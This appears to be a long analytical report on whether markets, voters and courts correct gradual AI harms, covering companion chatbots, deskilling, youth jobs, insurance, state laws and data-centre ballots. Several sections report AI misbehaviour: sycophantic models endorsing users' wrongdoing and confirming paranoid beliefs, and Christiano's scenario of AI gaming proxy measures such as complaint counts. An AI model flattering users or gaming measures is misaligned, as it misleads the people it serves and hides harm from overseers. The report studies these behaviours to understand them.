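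Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use a chatbot every day for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and socialised less. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, and everyone had a chatbot, so the heavy users might have become lonelier anyway. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of daily use. But a one-week study can't show much about what happens to friendships over five years. An ethics committee might well refuse to let researchers assign teenagers to an AI companion for that long, and few teenagers would keep using it as assigned.

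### Agreeing that it is a harm

Suppose that researchers established all of these effects beyond doubt. People could still disagree about whether to mind.

Payroll data show that employment has fallen for 23-year-olds in some occupations while holding steady or growing for their older colleagues. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, although that work ends when the buildings are finished. From these figures, one politician could conclude that a generation is being shut out of the professions, and another that the economy is moving workers to where it needs them, as it did when farms mechanised. They would be disagreeing partly about the future, since nobody knows whether the young workers missing from these jobs will find other routes to a career.

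It can also be hard to tell whether losing a skill is a harm. Few people regret the decline of mental arithmetic, because calculators are cheap and reliable. If AI that spots adenomas is always available and better than any doctor, it may not matter that doctors have got worse at spotting them without it. It does matter if the AI fails on unusual patients and doctors can no longer catch its mistakes. So whether deskilling is a harm depends on how the AI behaves in rare cases, and those are the cases hospitals have the least evidence about.

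People who might be harmed by AI companions often deny it. In the Gallup survey, about 93 percent of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, which makes it hard to say that chatbots have replaced human company for most of them. A user who calls her companion the best part of her day may be right, but she may also be describing dependence, especially if the company has tuned the chatbot to win her approval. There was a similar argument about smoking and free choice, but lung cancer eventually settled whether cigarettes were harmful, whereas doctors wouldn't record seeing friends less often as a cause of death.

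### How prosperity could hide a loss of influence

The difficulties so far have been ordinary, and researchers faced similar ones with asbestos and tobacco. Some writers expect AI to cause a worse problem by improving the figures people use to check whether things are going well.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, warned in his essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that machine learning would improve society's ability to pursue easily measured goals much more than its ability to pursue other goals. Machine learning works by trial and error against a measurable target, and some goals are hard to measure. For example, it is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have learned the truth, and easier to count reported crimes than all crimes.

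Using AI to improve a measure does good at first, because the measure and the real goal go together. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints will begin by preventing crime. As the system gets better, it runs out of easy ways to prevent crime and finds other ways to reduce complaints, such as discouraging people from making them. The figures keep improving while public safety gets worse. Christiano imagines the same happening to company profits, voters' satisfaction and investors' sense that their money is doing good, until people have little real influence over where society is going. He thinks there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

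Kulveit and colleagues also argue that output and income, which governments largely use to judge an economy, could both rise quickly while AI takes over the work and the decisions that gave people their influence. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of a country's income, and over ten years AI doubles that income while the workers' share falls to 33 percent. For every 100 dollars the country used to earn, workers got 60. Now it earns 200, and they get 66. Total pay has risen by a tenth, so most people feel better off, although workers' share of income has almost halved.

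The calculation also shows a weakness in the argument. Statisticians already publish labour's share of national income, so an economist could spot this change. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares that go to workers and to ordinary capital. The harm would be visible in these statistics but easy to overlook, because the figures that governments and newspapers watch most closely would look good.

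Nobody publishes regular figures on other kinds of influence, such as how well ministers understand the laws they sign, or how much of what citizens believe comes from systems that were trying to persuade them. Christiano's worry is hardest to answer for these kinds of influence.

Christiano's argument is strongest if AI can affect most of the relevant measures at once, which would be difficult. A police force that suppresses complaints does not control hospital admissions for stab wounds, and a chatbot company that raises its users' reported happiness does not control the suicide statistics. People can compare these measures and ask why they disagree. He also thinks many people will vaguely sense that something is wrong and may push for reform, but will aim it badly because they cannot say what the problem is.

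### Noticing a harm before anyone can measure it

A vague sense that something is wrong has often been enough to start an investigation. Lucy Deane reported on the dust in British asbestos factories in 1898, more than thirty years before a government study counted the sick. Journalists and psychiatrists were describing cases of "AI psychosis" in 2025 before anyone knew how common they were. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is over half a million people a week. Researchers can't tell from this estimate how many of them would have been ill anyway, but they had a figure to debate within months of the first stories.

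People who defend the visibility assumption can therefore say that it requires less than the four steps suggest, because society needs only enough suspicion to make somebody look, and the measurements can follow. But people also suspect harmless things, and suspicion depends on someone feeling hurt. Deane could see the dust, whereas the programmers in METR's first trial felt fine.

Economists have also been much quicker to collect data on AI than scientists were on lead. Forty years passed between Yandell Henderson's warning and Clair Patterson's measurements. The first version of the payroll study appeared less than three years after ChatGPT, and independent teams in several countries soon tested its conclusions with different data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes updated payroll figures every month. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment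 Tracker (CAIT)*, work with the state's employment department to track job losses through unemployment claims. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) adds AI exposure to official statistics. California and Connecticut have passed laws that will require employers to report more about AI and layoffs than New York's checkbox does.

Improving a survey can make trends harder to follow. The Census Bureau improved its survey of businesses in November 2025 by asking whether they used AI in any part of their work, so researchers can't directly compare the new answers with the old ones. Researchers also still depend on AI companies for some of the most useful information. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, chooses to publish about its customers' conversations to separate uses of AI that replace workers from uses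 that help them. They found the decline in young people's jobs only where AI mostly replaced tasks, which is their best evidence that AI is responsible. They would lose that evidence if Anthropic stopped publishing the data.

Some of the harms people feared most, including a wave of AI election manipulation and mass unemployment, have not appeared, even though many researchers were looking for them. Yale's Budget Lab found broad stability in the American labour market 33 months after ChatGPT's release (Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*). A year later the payroll study still found no economy-wide job losses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs regards the layoffs as delayed and expects employers to keep hiring and firing very little for another year.

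How reassuring these results are depends on how good the measurements are. If chatbots had cut the pay of exposed Danish workers by 5 percent by the end of 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard would almost certainly have found it, so their not finding it is good evidence that it hadn't happened. Nobody has a comparable way to measure professional skill or friendship. A health service could measure skill fairly cheaply by having a random sample of doctors do a few examinations each month without AI and recording what they find. It would need to start while enough doctors can still do the examinations well unaided, because otherwise it would have no baseline for measuring how much skill they later lost.

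## Do markets punish gradual AI harms or reward them?

A market can correct a harm that nobody has measured. If a restaurant makes people ill, they stop going, and the owner loses money whether or not a health inspector ever visits. The customers don't need a comparison group, because each of them only has to remember getting ill and eat somewhere else.

For markets to punish a harm, the customer has to bear it herself, notice it, link it to the product and be able to switch to something better. An accountant whose chatbot makes arithmetic mistakes meets all four conditions. She has to redo the work, she knows where the mistakes came from, and she can try a rival chatbot the same afternoon. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to fix arithmetic, but much less reason to fix harms that appear years later or fall on somebody else.

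| Who is hurt | Example | What the customer notices | What the customer tends to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, now | A wrong answer | The mistake | Complain or switch |
| The user, years later | A lost skill or dependence on a companion | A product that saves time or cheers her up | Keep paying until the harm appears |
| Somebody else | A neglected friend, or a trainee whom a firm did not hire | Better evenings or a lower wage bill | Keep paying |

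Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality, and customers have little personal reason to avoid causing it. They sometimes pay to protect their own future, with gym memberships, nicotine gum and apps that lock their phones, but they buy these because they already know about the problem. A lawyer who cannot tell that her judgement is weakening won't look for software that would preserve it, and if she finds out after ten years, switching to another chatbot won't restore it.

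The best-studied test case is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too much. It can irritate users immediately, distort their judgement over time and hurt the people they quarrel with.

### The update that flattered too much

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model fawning. The company explained this briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at greater length on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Together the two posts describe in unusual detail how a company weighed its customers' approval.

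During training, a model writes answers, the company scores them on several measures, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

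The company then tested the new version on its standard sets of test questions, with good results. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other people's, and these users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked with the model said it felt "slightly off", but they did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and its safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague unease.

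The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's policy of learning from each release worked here, and customers' complaints helped. But customers' approval had also led OpenAI to release the update. People who pressed a button after a pleasant answer, or tried the model briefly in a test, rewarded the behaviour that the company soon had to remove. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy, and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good.

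The speed of the change probably made it easier to notice, because users could compare Wednesday's ChatGPT with Saturday's. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. If the same amount of flattery had been added in five small steps, users would have had no such contrast, and each step might have passed its A/B test.

### The protests when GPT-4o went away

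On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most users. One improvement it listed was that GPT-5 encouraged less unhealthy emotional reliance. Protests started within hours, and within days the company had restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days that August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work. Many objected mainly to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why the protesters objected but very little about the hundreds of millions of people who said nothing.

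OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time permanently, explaining that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, while the company faced several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned it (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). Some users tried to build their own copies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

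In Hirschman's terms, these users relied on voice because exit was hard. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that many people valued what they had built up with the model over long use. Wu argues that another model is not a real alternative if users cannot take what they built with them. Attachment therefore makes it harder for users to switch, and it can turn them against the remedy. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) raises the possibility that governments can control such behaviour only before many people become attached.

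OpenAI credits customer complaints with shaping the personality of its next models, which let users choose a friendlier tone and adjust the warmth. That may be harmless, since a chatbot can be warm without agreeing with everything, and a writer who loses a working tool overnight has an ordinary consumer grievance. But the people who complained pushed for the qualities that had made them attached, and people who had become less dependent ran no equivalent campaign.

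The company still retired the model eventually. Few users were left by then, so this probably cost it little, and the lawsuits gave it another reason. The decision is therefore weak evidence that a company would withdraw a harmful product at the height of its popularity.

### Do people prefer what harms them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum members had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of them. The models also endorsed 47 percent of statements describing harmful acts, such as lying or forging a supervisor's signature.

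The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a flattering version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did.

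After the live conversations, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" than the others did, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75 percent of those who received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who received the flattering one.

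People nevertheless preferred the flattery. They rated the quality of the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it. They often called it "objective" or "fair", so they had not noticed the harm. The person who was owed an apology was not a customer. In one experiment, people who knew the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a human had written it, but it changed their judgement just as much.

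Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, but their experiments support a slightly narrower claim. The experiments had no neutral reply, so they compared being told you are right with being told you are wrong, which few people like. They also measured what people intended after a single conversation. People may resent a friend's criticism at first and years later trust that friend most. The experiments cannot show whether users would learn to value an honest chatbot in the same way.

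In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations and rate each one for its potential to leave the user with false beliefs, replace her moral judgement, or make personal decisions for her.

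Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Milder problems were common on some subjects. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

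The researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where the text showed signs that harm had already happened, ratings depended on the type of harm. They were much lower than average when users expressed regret at sending a message that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", but higher than average when users had come to believe something false.

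People therefore seem to punish a chatbot when they recognise what it has done to them and reward it when they don't. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because the researchers identified regretted messages by looking for regret. But the high ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are a warning about customer feedback, because people can't report being misled if they don't know it happened. The people who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and a single conversation can't show what happened to someone over a year.

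The company's training can soften or amplify the effect of what customers reward. Anthropic uses a separate model to predict which answers people will prefer, and Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 prompts they had written to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of harmful ones much. So its scores did not reflect users' approval as closely as the thumbs data might suggest, but they didn't correct the problem either.

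### Insurers, business customers and investors

Harm to people who are not customers can still cost a company money if the law makes it pay. Insurers that cover these payments can charge careless companies more, giving those companies a reason to make their chatbots safer before anyone is hurt.

So far, many American insurers have preferred to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced clauses that remove generative AI from general liability insurance, which most firms rely on when they injure someone or damage property. The clauses cover any system trained on data that can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors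 and professional firms. It applies even when a client fails to notice that somebody else's material was made with AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI insurance exclusions in force, and no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says many companies do not know they have lost this cover. Her company helps insurers price AI risk, so she benefits if they worry about it.

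A company can infer from an exclusion that its insurer is worried about a risk, but not how large the risk is or how to reduce it. In theory, a company that has to bear its own losses will be more careful, but one that wrongly believes it is insured has no reason to change. Exclusions also prevent careful companies from earning lower premiums, and if a company without cover goes bankrupt, the people it hurt may get nothing. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the clauses, replies that insurers who could not exclude a new risk might refuse to insure the client at all.

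Insurers may still start pricing AI risks. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that strict exclusions make a policy less attractive, and that some insurers may charge extra for AI risks instead. S&P Global describes a startup called Testudo that plans to insure them. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that some older cyber and property policies may also still pay for losses involving AI.

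Even well-priced insurance would cover only what a court might order a company to pay. Most AI lawsuits so far concern matters such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and statements to shareholders. A graduate has no claim against a firm that never hired her, so her loss would not affect the firm's premiums. Insurers also have good reason to exclude harms that might take thirty years to appear, which would leave those harms unpriced. Some insurers sold liability policies to asbestos companies, and claims that arrived decades later helped bring Lloyd's of London close to ruin in the early 1990s.

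Companies that buy AI have more bargaining power than individuals, but they have mainly used it to protect themselves. Large AI suppliers generally promise not to train their models on business customers' data, and since 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend commercial customers who are sued for copyright infringement over what its AI tools produce.

A business customer can sometimes look further ahead than an individual. A hospital that expects to employ a doctor for twenty years will suffer if she loses her skill, and it has the records to find out. It could refuse to buy a diagnostic system that gives doctors no practice working without AI. A law firm has less reason to worry about hiring too few trainees, since it can hope to recruit experienced lawyers trained by other firms, and every firm can hope for the same.

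Investors also focus mainly on their own losses. They have sued companies over misleading statements about AI, which should discourage exaggeration. But if a company replaces its junior staff with software, increases its profits, and reports both accurately, it has not misled its shareholders, and many of them will be pleased.

### Customers who left over harm to others

Customers sometimes leave a company over its treatment of other people. In April 2025 the chief executive of Duolingo, a language-learning app, announced that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Users protested online, and some deleted the app. He later said he had not given enough context, and in August he told investors that the backlash had helped keep growth in daily users at the low end of the company's forecast. Even so, Duolingo had about 40 percent more daily users than a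 year earlier, and it went on using AI to make its courses.

A larger protest came in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government cut ties with Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. Some ChatGPT users cancelled their subscriptions, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Within days, OpenAI added terms to its agreement barring the use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

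In the OpenAI case, customers knew which company was responsible, had dramatic news to react to, and could switch to a rival in two minutes. Duolingo's users had something to object to only because its chief executive had written an announcement. If he had quietly let contracts expire, most users would probably never have known.

### The case for markets

People who trust markets can fairly reply that a few years of chatbots is a short trial. Competition should eventually supply alternatives, since some parents, schools and employers will pay for a chatbot that disagrees with people, just as some drivers paid extra for safer cars before the law required them. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models from rival companies in several countries, and all of them flattered users. But those companies had barely begun to measure flattery, and customers can't choose a more honest chatbot until somebody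 publishes a comparison. Independent ratings of sycophancy would cost little to produce and would help customers notice flattery they now miss.

Reputation matters too. OpenAI withdrew its April update partly because the flattery embarrassed it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars suggests that a company with a bad safety record can lose its business. But people will seldom blame a company whose product contributes slightly to a nationwide decline in friendship.

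The best reply is that serious defenders of markets never expected them to work without law. Friedrich Hayek, a leading twentieth-century critic of state planning, accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices cannot deal with factory smoke or some effects of deforestation, because the damage is not confined to the property's owner. He thought governments had to find a substitute for prices in such cases. On this view, when a market rewards flattery or the loss of training posts, the remedy is a rule that makes companies bear the cost and lets them compete to find the cheapest way to comply.

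That defence moves much of the burden from customers to courts and legislatures. Liability law can make companies pay for harm that market prices leave out when a particular person can prove an injury. For a harm spread thinly over millions of people, a legislature would need something closer to a tobacco tax, which smokers pay without anyone having to prove that a particular cigarette harmed them. To set the rate of such a tax on chatbots or automated work, legislators would first need some idea of how much harm each does.

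## Do voters, courts and lawmakers act on AI harms they can see?

When markets don't reduce a harm, correction depends on the response assumption, which is that people who see a harm can get somebody to reduce it. A tax on chatbots or automated work, for example, would need legislators willing to vote for it. Political scientists have long studied when elected governments do what citizens want. Since 2024, several AI harms have been visible enough to show how quickly courts, voters and legislatures respond.

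### What moves elected governments

A politician who prevents a harm may get no credit for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared American disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster, but not for money spent preparing for one. They estimate that a dollar of preparation prevents about fifteen dollars of future damage.

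The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes that voters are so short-sighted, arguing that legislators underestimate public support for preparation and could win votes by funding it. Both findings could be right, since people may favour preparation when asked about it but remember a relief cheque better than a flood that did no damage. Living in danger doesn't seem to increase support much, as people in wildfire country and on hurricane coasts are no keener on preparation than people elsewhere. A law against chatbot features that foster dependence would have the same political weakness as a flood wall, because voters wouldn't know which friendships it had saved.

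Even when the public knows what it wants, it may not get it. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the results with the preferences of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups. Wealthy people and business groups had substantial independent influence. After accounting for these groups, Gilens and Page found that average citizens had little or no influence. The government also tended to keep existing policies, and changes that 80 percent of the public wanted happened only about 43 percent of the time.

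Critics accepted the data but disputed what they meant. The political scientist Omar Bashir argued that middle-income and wealthy Americans want such similar things that the statistical test would miss much of the influence average citizens had. Peter Enns pointed out that, because of this overlap, policy usually matches what average citizens want anyway. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the two income groups were on opposite sides of only 185 of the 1,779 proposals in the same data, and that the wealthy got their way on 53 percent of those.

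In a reply that Election Law Blog excerpted, Gilens and Page called some of the criticisms sensible but stood by their finding. Their best point is that agreeing with the wealthy protects average citizens only while the agreement lasts. That matters for AI because wealthy people own most company shares and gain most when firms replace staff with software. Rich and middle-income voters may well agree about protecting children from chatbots but disagree about taxing automation.

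Public attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts usually know about a problem before the public cares. Then some event alarms people, who also feel confident that the problem can be solved quickly. As they gradually learn what they would have to give up to solve it, often including something they enjoy, they lose interest, and another problem takes its place. Downs thought this was most likely when a problem hurts a minority while the arrangements behind it benefit most people or a powerful few. Several gradual AI harms fit this description fairly well.

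Governments tend to create or reorganise agencies when public concern peaks or just afterwards, and the agencies usually remain after concern fades. A harm that never alarms the public may therefore never get an agency.

### Companion chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that her son's long and intimate conversations with the app's chatbots had led to his death. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

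In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. A senator announced an investigation the day after the report, and within about two weeks Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and talk of self-harm with teenagers. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. By then the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, had sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

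Binding rules came soon afterwards. In November 2025 a New York law took effect that makes companion chatbot operators respond to signs of suicidal thinking and remind users that they are talking to a machine. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, imposes similar duties. It also requires a reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors, and it lets injured people sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it but vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he feared it would in effect ban children from using such products. New York's law took effect about a year after Garcia sued and twenty months after her son died, while the first binding controls on tobacco took fifteen years.

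Lawsuits have led to payments but few rulings. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google settled Garcia's case and, according to ABC 17 News, four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not publish the terms. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled a teenager's social media case in October, when it was already at trial. A settlement can help a family and push a company to change its product. But it leaves the next family without a ruling on whether a chatbot caused a death, and it may keep the company's documents out of public view.

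Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Its revenue had also been weak, so lawsuits only partly explain the bankruptcy. Lawsuits against larger companies continue. In the same month, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three new cases against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

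Within nine months of SB 243 taking effect, Newsom signed another California law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, whose mother held his photograph at the event (Associated Press, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026). The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Companies that fail to act may be liable. Operators must either work out every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). OpenAI supported the law.

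Other states are moving in the same direction. New York's legislature voted unanimously in June to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 bills about chatbots in 37 states this year. Congress has done much less, and PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes the states as filling the gap.

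These laws mostly address emergencies. A procedure for users who mention suicide does nothing for a 40-year-old who has slowly stopped seeing her friends. California's time limits come closer to addressing gradual harm, because they apply to every child and not only to those in crisis. The limits are too new for anyone to know whether they work, or how many teenagers who reach the limit on one chatbot open another.

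### Data centres on the ballot

AI companies run their models in data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and often a lot of water. Neighbours complain about higher bills, noise and polluted air. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) traces much of the current opposition to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black residents' groups fought pollution from a site belonging to Elon Musk's xAI.

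By 3 November 2026, data centre construction had reached ballots in ten states. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures that would restrict it. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. According to Mahoney, citizens rather than elected officials proposed more than half of the measures.

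*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 of the votes were in Ohio. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a billion-dollar data centre, residents removed the mayor and two commissioners who had backed it. The paper also cites an exit poll in which 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. In Edgewater, Florida, voters wrote a ban into the city's charter. Downs would expect enthusiasm for such bans to fade as people learn what they cost in tax revenue and construction work, but a charter ban stays in force until someone organises a vote to repeal it.

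State politicians also responded, some of them before the election. Texas governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to halt data centre permits, six weeks before the vote. Indian states likewise gave out more food when elections were near. Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who blamed him for the speed of construction and wanted a moratorium until the legislature could pass rules on water, electricity and land. In Georgia, Democrats won a third seat on the five-member commission that regulates utilities, which gave them control of it for the first time since 1996. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, links their gains there to anger about electricity bills but warns that statewide victories rarely depend on a single issue.

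These results are the best evidence so far that voters can stop something the AI industry badly wants. But they corrected only the kind of harm that a town can prevent by refusing a building. If Piqua keeps Meta out, Meta can build somewhere else. Piqua can't refuse the models that run there, and its residents can still lose their jobs to them.

The votes could still affect AI as a whole. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 45 percent of planned US data centre capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres. If many of those plans fail, computing power will become scarcer and AI may spread more slowly. That would give people more time to adapt, but it would delay useful applications as well as harmful ones.

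Some voters probably had wider worries. In the exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 56 percent said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate for Congress. The question combined the two, so it is unclear how many were thinking about jobs or children and how many about their electricity bills.

### Federal and European rules

State laws matter so much in the United States because Congress has passed few AI laws of its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. AI companies complained that fifty sets of rules would slow them down. State officials of both parties and child-safety groups opposed the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed removing it, said the moratorium could let technology companies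 go on exploiting children and creative artists.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked for a proposal that Congress could use to override those laws with a national standard. The order said that the proposal should leave alone state laws on child safety and most of those on data centre infrastructure, the two subjects on which the public response has been fastest. It gave no such protection to state laws on, for example, discrimination by automated hiring systems.

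The administration has since asked the companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may well catch careless model testing, but they would have no obvious reason to count the trainees whom the companies' customers have stopped hiring.

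The European Union began with much broader rules and then postponed some of them. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Companies must manage the risks, keep records and let people supervise the system. Those duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards for complying were not ready and partly because businesses and some governments found the rules burdensome. European lawmakers then agreed to move the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices.

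There was a reasonable case for waiting, since companies cannot easily meet unfinished standards. But in the same package that delayed those duties, lawmakers banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. This came shortly after a scandal in which users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced such images in large numbers. Applicants rejected by a biased program usually don't know they are victims, unlike a woman who finds a fake sexual image of herself.

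### The industry's money

AI companies and their investors have spent money to influence who writes the rules, most of it through super PACs. These are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

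AI industry money has gone to two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest in June over the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not stop the policy by defeating Bores.

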